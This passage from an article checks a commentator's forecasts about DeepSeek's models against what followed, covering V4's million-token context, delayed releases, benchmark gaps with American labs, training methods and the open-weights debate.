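Better testing would not have ended the disagreement, since Mowshowitz had already titled a section of his R1 post "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". They both admired DeepSeek's work on mathematics but hoped it would lead to opposite outcomes. Mowshowitz welcomed DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to find the mistakes in its own proofs, because he would rather see DeepSeek build specialised tools than a general frontier model. Teortaxes saw it as a step towards giving everyone the most powerful AI. DeepSeek's 2026 risk policy, which allows it to withhold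 the weights of its largest models, has since moved the company a little towards Mowshowitz's position. If DeepSeek does withhold a model, Teortaxes will have to choose between defending the company and defending open weights.

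## Have Teortaxes' judgements of DeepSeek held up?

Teortaxes has been better at predicting what DeepSeek would build than when it would arrive or how it would compare with other companies' models. The forecasts about V4's design held up well, but a forecast of two specific models was wrong, as was one about how soon DeepSeek would catch up in coding.

These claims can't show how often Teortaxes is right overall. Most are known because Mowshowitz or someone else quoted them, often because they were bold, and nobody has checked the many unquoted posts.

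| Date | Claim | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1's missing features, such as function calling, would be easy to add | Tool use came within months, but software engineering remained a weakness | Mixed |
| January 2025 | Long context was the top priority for V4 | V4 had a one-million-token window | Held |
| January 2025 | "A very smart V3.5 soon", then R2 | DeepSeek released neither | Failed |
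| January 2025 | The Chinese government would stay blind to DeepSeek's method | Officials took notice, but reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards chips that delayed it | Mixed |
| January 2025 | With enough computing power, DeepSeek could match OpenAI's o3 in a month | DeepSeek remained short of chips | Untestable |
| August 2025 | V3.1 had about the same ceiling as R1-0528 | An independent index scored V3.1 at 60 and R1 at 59 | Held |
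| August 2025 | V3.1 was a trial for a unified V4 | V4 combined three reasoning modes in one model | Held |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeek would probably be first to open-source AGI, but not first to build it | Moonshot leads among open models | Open |
| December 2025 | V3.2 was frontier except in coding and agentic tasks | It was strong in mathematics but behind in most practical uses | Mixed |
| December 2025 | Coding and agentic tasks would take "one more update" | V4 still trailed the American models | Failed |
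| December 2025 | Distillation couldn't produce Speciale's peak performance | Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation, which doesn't settle the point | Open |
| June 2026 | V4.1 would get 5 to 8 times the RL compute of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and so beat it | V4.1 Flash probably beats it, but the multiple is unconfirmed | Open |

### Missing features and long context

R1 lacked function calling, the ability to use outside software tools, but DeepSeek offered it with V3.1 by August 2025. By December, V3.2 could reason while using tools, and DeepSeek said it had built over 1,800 training environments and 85,000 complex instructions for agent training. Teortaxes was right that nothing fundamental stood in the way, though the amount of work suggests that the addition was not easy. Software engineering was on the same list of gaps, and DeepSeek was still behind in it more than a year later.

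The forecast about context was more impressive. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz quotes Teortaxes writing that "Unlimited context is their highest priority for V4." V3.1 could handle 128,000 tokens, and fifteen months after the forecast, V4 could handle a million. DeepSeek put that figure in the title of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

A model stores some numbers for every token it has read and uses them each time it generates a new one, so long texts require a lot of computation and storage. DeepSeek used two methods to reduce both. One merges the stored entries for neighbouring tokens and then uses only the most relevant merged entries, while the other merges many more entries together and uses all the merged entries. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the storage that V3.2 needs.

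It also uses the long window reasonably well. On MRCR, a test of finding details in a very long text, DeepSeek measured V4 Pro at 83.5, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. A million tokens isn't unlimited, but Teortaxes correctly predicted where DeepSeek would put most of its design effort.

### V3.5, R2 and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek never released a V3.5 or an R2. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then combined the two lines in V3.1.

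However, Teortaxes may have been right about the plan. Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the Financial Times, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that R2 had been due in May. Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out. The company had persistent technical problems training R2 on them, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. One of the reporters' sources said these problems were the main reason for the delay.

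Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese news site 36Kr reported a similar story about V4, which ChinaTalk translated in *DeepSeek V4* (2026). Insiders told Zhou about a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while DeepSeek was adapting to new chips and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but they agree on the chips. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek probably still trained V4 on Nvidia hardware.

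Teortaxes thought R1's method would keep improving with more computing power, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "is blind to this and will remain blind", and joked that one could model the party as part of an elaborate scheme by Washington. The party wasn't blind to DeepSeek, since officials were discussing its choice of chips within months and a state fund later invested. But the Huawei episode suggests that officials may not have understood what DeepSeek needed. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the company had said that its main constraint was computing power, and officials responded by advising it not to use the chips it had.

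### An o3-level model in a month

By January 2025 OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, but not released it. Teortaxes wrote that DeepSeek "could do an o3-level model in a month if they had the compute." Mowshowitz wouldn't rule this out, but he doubted that DeepSeek could get there purely by scaling up, and remarked that the belief that a method will keep scaling has a record "of working right up until it doesn't". Nobody can check Teortaxes' claim, because DeepSeek never got the 32,000-node cluster he imagined.

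Teortaxes based the claim on the view that a strong base model plus GRPO was "the whole recipe". GRPO is DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times and the training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. DeepSeek still used it for V4 over a year later, with similar settings. But it used GRPO to train specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then added another step to combine them, in which a single model wrote its own answers and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for each next word.

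DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1 Flash describes no new training algorithms after the initial training on text and images. The company attributes the changes in later training to more data, tasks and attempts. Teortaxes was therefore largely right that the basic method would last, but calling it the whole recipe left out the huge number of tasks DeepSeek had to produce.

In the exchange about multi-agent training, Teortaxes had also written "RLHF dies in 2025", referring to the usual way of refining chatbots with people's ratings. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the conventional separate scoring model, which learns from many such ratings. V4 instead grades answers itself against written criteria, guided by only a small set of human annotations. This greatly reduces one company's use of human feedback but doesn't quite end RLHF.

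### V3.1 as a trial for V4

When V3.1 appeared in August 2025, Teortaxes wrote that it seemed to have "the same performance ceiling as 0528", with small gains on some problems and small losses on others. The main change was that one model could now answer with or without reasoning, and it used at most half as many reasoning tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored V3.1 at 60 and R1 at 59.

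DeepSeek's own results looked better than that. It reported 66% on SWE, a test of fixing real software, and V3.1 also scored 71.6% on aider's coding benchmark, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4. Mowshowitz doubted that these scores reflected ordinary use, because he thought people would have been "shouting it from the rooftops" if the model were that good. He tried to poll his followers, but well over 90% of those who responded only wanted to see the results. He concluded that V3.1 was a small upgrade, much as Teortaxes had.

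Teortaxes also saw V3.1 as "a trial balloon before V4 that'll be unified out of the box". V4 did turn out to be unified, with one mode that answers at once, one that reasons and one that reasons for as long as it can. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for each mode, with different penalties for long answers, before combining them. On questions from a February 2026 mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 31.7% without reasoning, 94.0% with it and 95.2% at maximum effort.

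### Was V3.2 at the frontier?

Teortaxes greeted V3.2 with "It's frontier", making an exception for coding and agentic tasks. DeepSeek was more modest, and in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) rated the model as comparable to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were also out. If the frontier means the best models available at the time, DeepSeek's comparison put V3.2 a little behind it.

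Mowshowitz concluded in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* that V3.2 was not a frontier model for most practical purposes and probably performed worse than its benchmarks suggested. One user, Jake Halloran, tested it for about ten minutes and called it "gpt 5ish". Mowshowitz also noted DeepSeek's admission in the V3.2 paper that open models had been falling further behind closed ones since R1.

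Teortaxes had a better case in mathematics. Speciale tied with Gemini 3 Pro for the top score on the IUMB mathematics benchmark and cost $1.07, compared with $20.64 for GPT-5. But Teortaxes considered Speciale worse than V3.2 for everyday use.

The remaining question was whether the American labs' lead in agentic work was real. When Teortaxes called their models "benchmaxxed", a user named hallerite replied that the next big agentic test might settle the question. Teortaxes then softened the charge to "usemaxxed". Mowshowitz accepted that V3.2's core abilities might be only a few months behind, but thought this was very different from being a few months behind in practice.

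A test of roughly the kind hallerite wanted came in October 2026, though with newer models. Yang (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index. Private questions or hidden answers now made up 60% of the weight, and the index put much more emphasis on practical agentic work. The gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. If American labs had mainly been tuning their models to public tests, the gap should have shrunk. The result fits "usemaxxed" much better, though that still means the leader has a real advantage in the work customers do.

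### "One more update"

Teortaxes expected DeepSeek to close the coding and agentic gap with "one more update". The next major update, V4 in April 2026, didn't close it. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that V4 and the other leading open models still lagged behind closed ones as coding agents. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4 Pro approached Claude Opus 4.5, the model people had been comparing with V3.2 in December, but Anthropic had since released Opus 4.6.

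DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months in reasoning, where the model was stronger. ChinaTalk's writers felt the gap was larger. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt both put it at about seven months. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, thought the gap might be growing because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. A third fellow, Michael Horowitz, also put the American models ahead but thought it mattered more whose models would be widely adopted. V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors.

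Chinese testers had mixed opinions of V4's coding. One blogger translated by ChinaTalk found that V4 Pro could go straight to the cause of an obscure bug, much like the GPT and Opus models, but sometimes forgot details in large projects. The outlet BusinessAlert thought V4 wasn't good enough to lead real programming work and was too slow to carry out another model's plans.

DeepSeek came much closer with V4.1 Flash that September. DeepInfra, a company that hosts models, has published DeepSeek's own results, which include these percentages on agentic tests:

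| Test | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 62.7 | 74.2 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench | 43.2 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 34.4 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 51.8 |

V4.1 Flash narrowly led on the first three but was well behind Opus 5 on the two harder versions of Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek attributed the model's deficit on version 4.0 to scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, found that early outside evidence supported the model's value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence. He calculated that having an agent reread the same 500,000 tokens a hundred times would cost about $0.15 at DeepSeek's off-peak rate, against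 $25 for Opus 5.

An October update improved the model again. Osawa, in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, reported that it had brought DeepSeek closer to the frontier. The updated model scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. That was the highest score of any model with published weights, and higher than the 25.7% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So DeepSeek did become competitive at coding, but it took at least two major releases, and the leading American models had improved in the meantime.

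### Speciale and distillation

Teortaxes thought Speciale's best results showed a change that "you can't touch with distillation". This is plausible, because a model that only imitates another model's answers will usually struggle to surpass that model, whereas reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can reward solutions that no other model has supplied.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. Horowitz wrote that DeepSeek had created over 24,000 fake accounts and conducted more than 16 million interactions, but these totals may cover all three labs Anthropic accused. The White House made a similar accusation against Chinese companies the day before V4 came out. McGuire thought distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars or more in research costs, but gave no calculation.

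Even if the accusation is entirely correct, it doesn't refute Teortaxes. A lab could use Claude's answers for some of its training data and still get its best mathematical results from reinforcement learning. To settle the matter, someone would need to know what data DeepSeek used for Speciale and how much each part contributed. The technique for combining V4's specialists is also called distillation, but in that case DeepSeek's model learned from other DeepSeek models.

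### V4.1 against GLM-5.2

In June 2026 Teortaxes predicted that DeepSeek's V4.1 would beat Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because it would get 5 to 8 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. GLM-5.2 was then the best open model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave it 51 points, against 44 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

V4.1 Flash has probably passed it. A July update to the older V4 Flash had already reached 50 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash did much better than V4 Flash, scoring 31.2% against 7.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example.

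The later index scores look worse only because Artificial Analysis kept changing the tests, so none of them can be compared with GLM-5.2's 51. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported that V4.1 Flash scored 40 at its launch, still enough to overtake V4 Pro. The October update scored 45 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, and 32 on version 5.

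Zhipu had also released newer models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* gave that model a score of 57 in August, on a slightly revised version of the June index. In October, V4.1 Flash and the full GLM-5.3 tied on version 5 of the index, so beating GLM-5.2 did not give DeepSeek a clear lead over Zhipu.

The reason Teortaxes gave is harder to check. DeepSeek's launch announcement credited "larger-scale RL post-training" but did not say how much DeepSeek used, and testing the predicted multiple would also require Zhipu's figure. V4.1 Flash also had a new architecture and 45 trillion tokens of initial training, compared with 32 trillion for V4 Flash, so reinforcement learning was not the only change.

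The larger V4.1 Pro may be a better test. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported on 8 November that DeepSeek seemed to be trying it out on some users. A developer who maintains the agent software LobeHub found that the model offered as V4 Pro now passed 32 of his 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version. The two versions were about equally likely to solve a task at least once, but the new one was better at solving it three times in a row. This is one person's private test, and it was a guess that the new model was V4.1 Pro.

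### First to open-source AGI?

Teortaxes's longest-range forecast was that DeepSeek would probably not be the first to build artificial general intelligence, but would "likely be the first to make it open source". Teortaxes based this on DeepSeek's record of cheaply matching the leading labs in mathematics, most recently when DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

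The first half of the forecast looks right for now, since American companies still have the strongest models. The second half looks weaker than it did in 2025, because other open models now compete with DeepSeek's. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 32 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

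That comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, since V4.1 Flash is the smallest model in its family and V4.1 Pro could narrow the gap. But DeepSeek would also have to publish the weights, and an AGI would be an obvious model to withhold under its 2026 risk policy.
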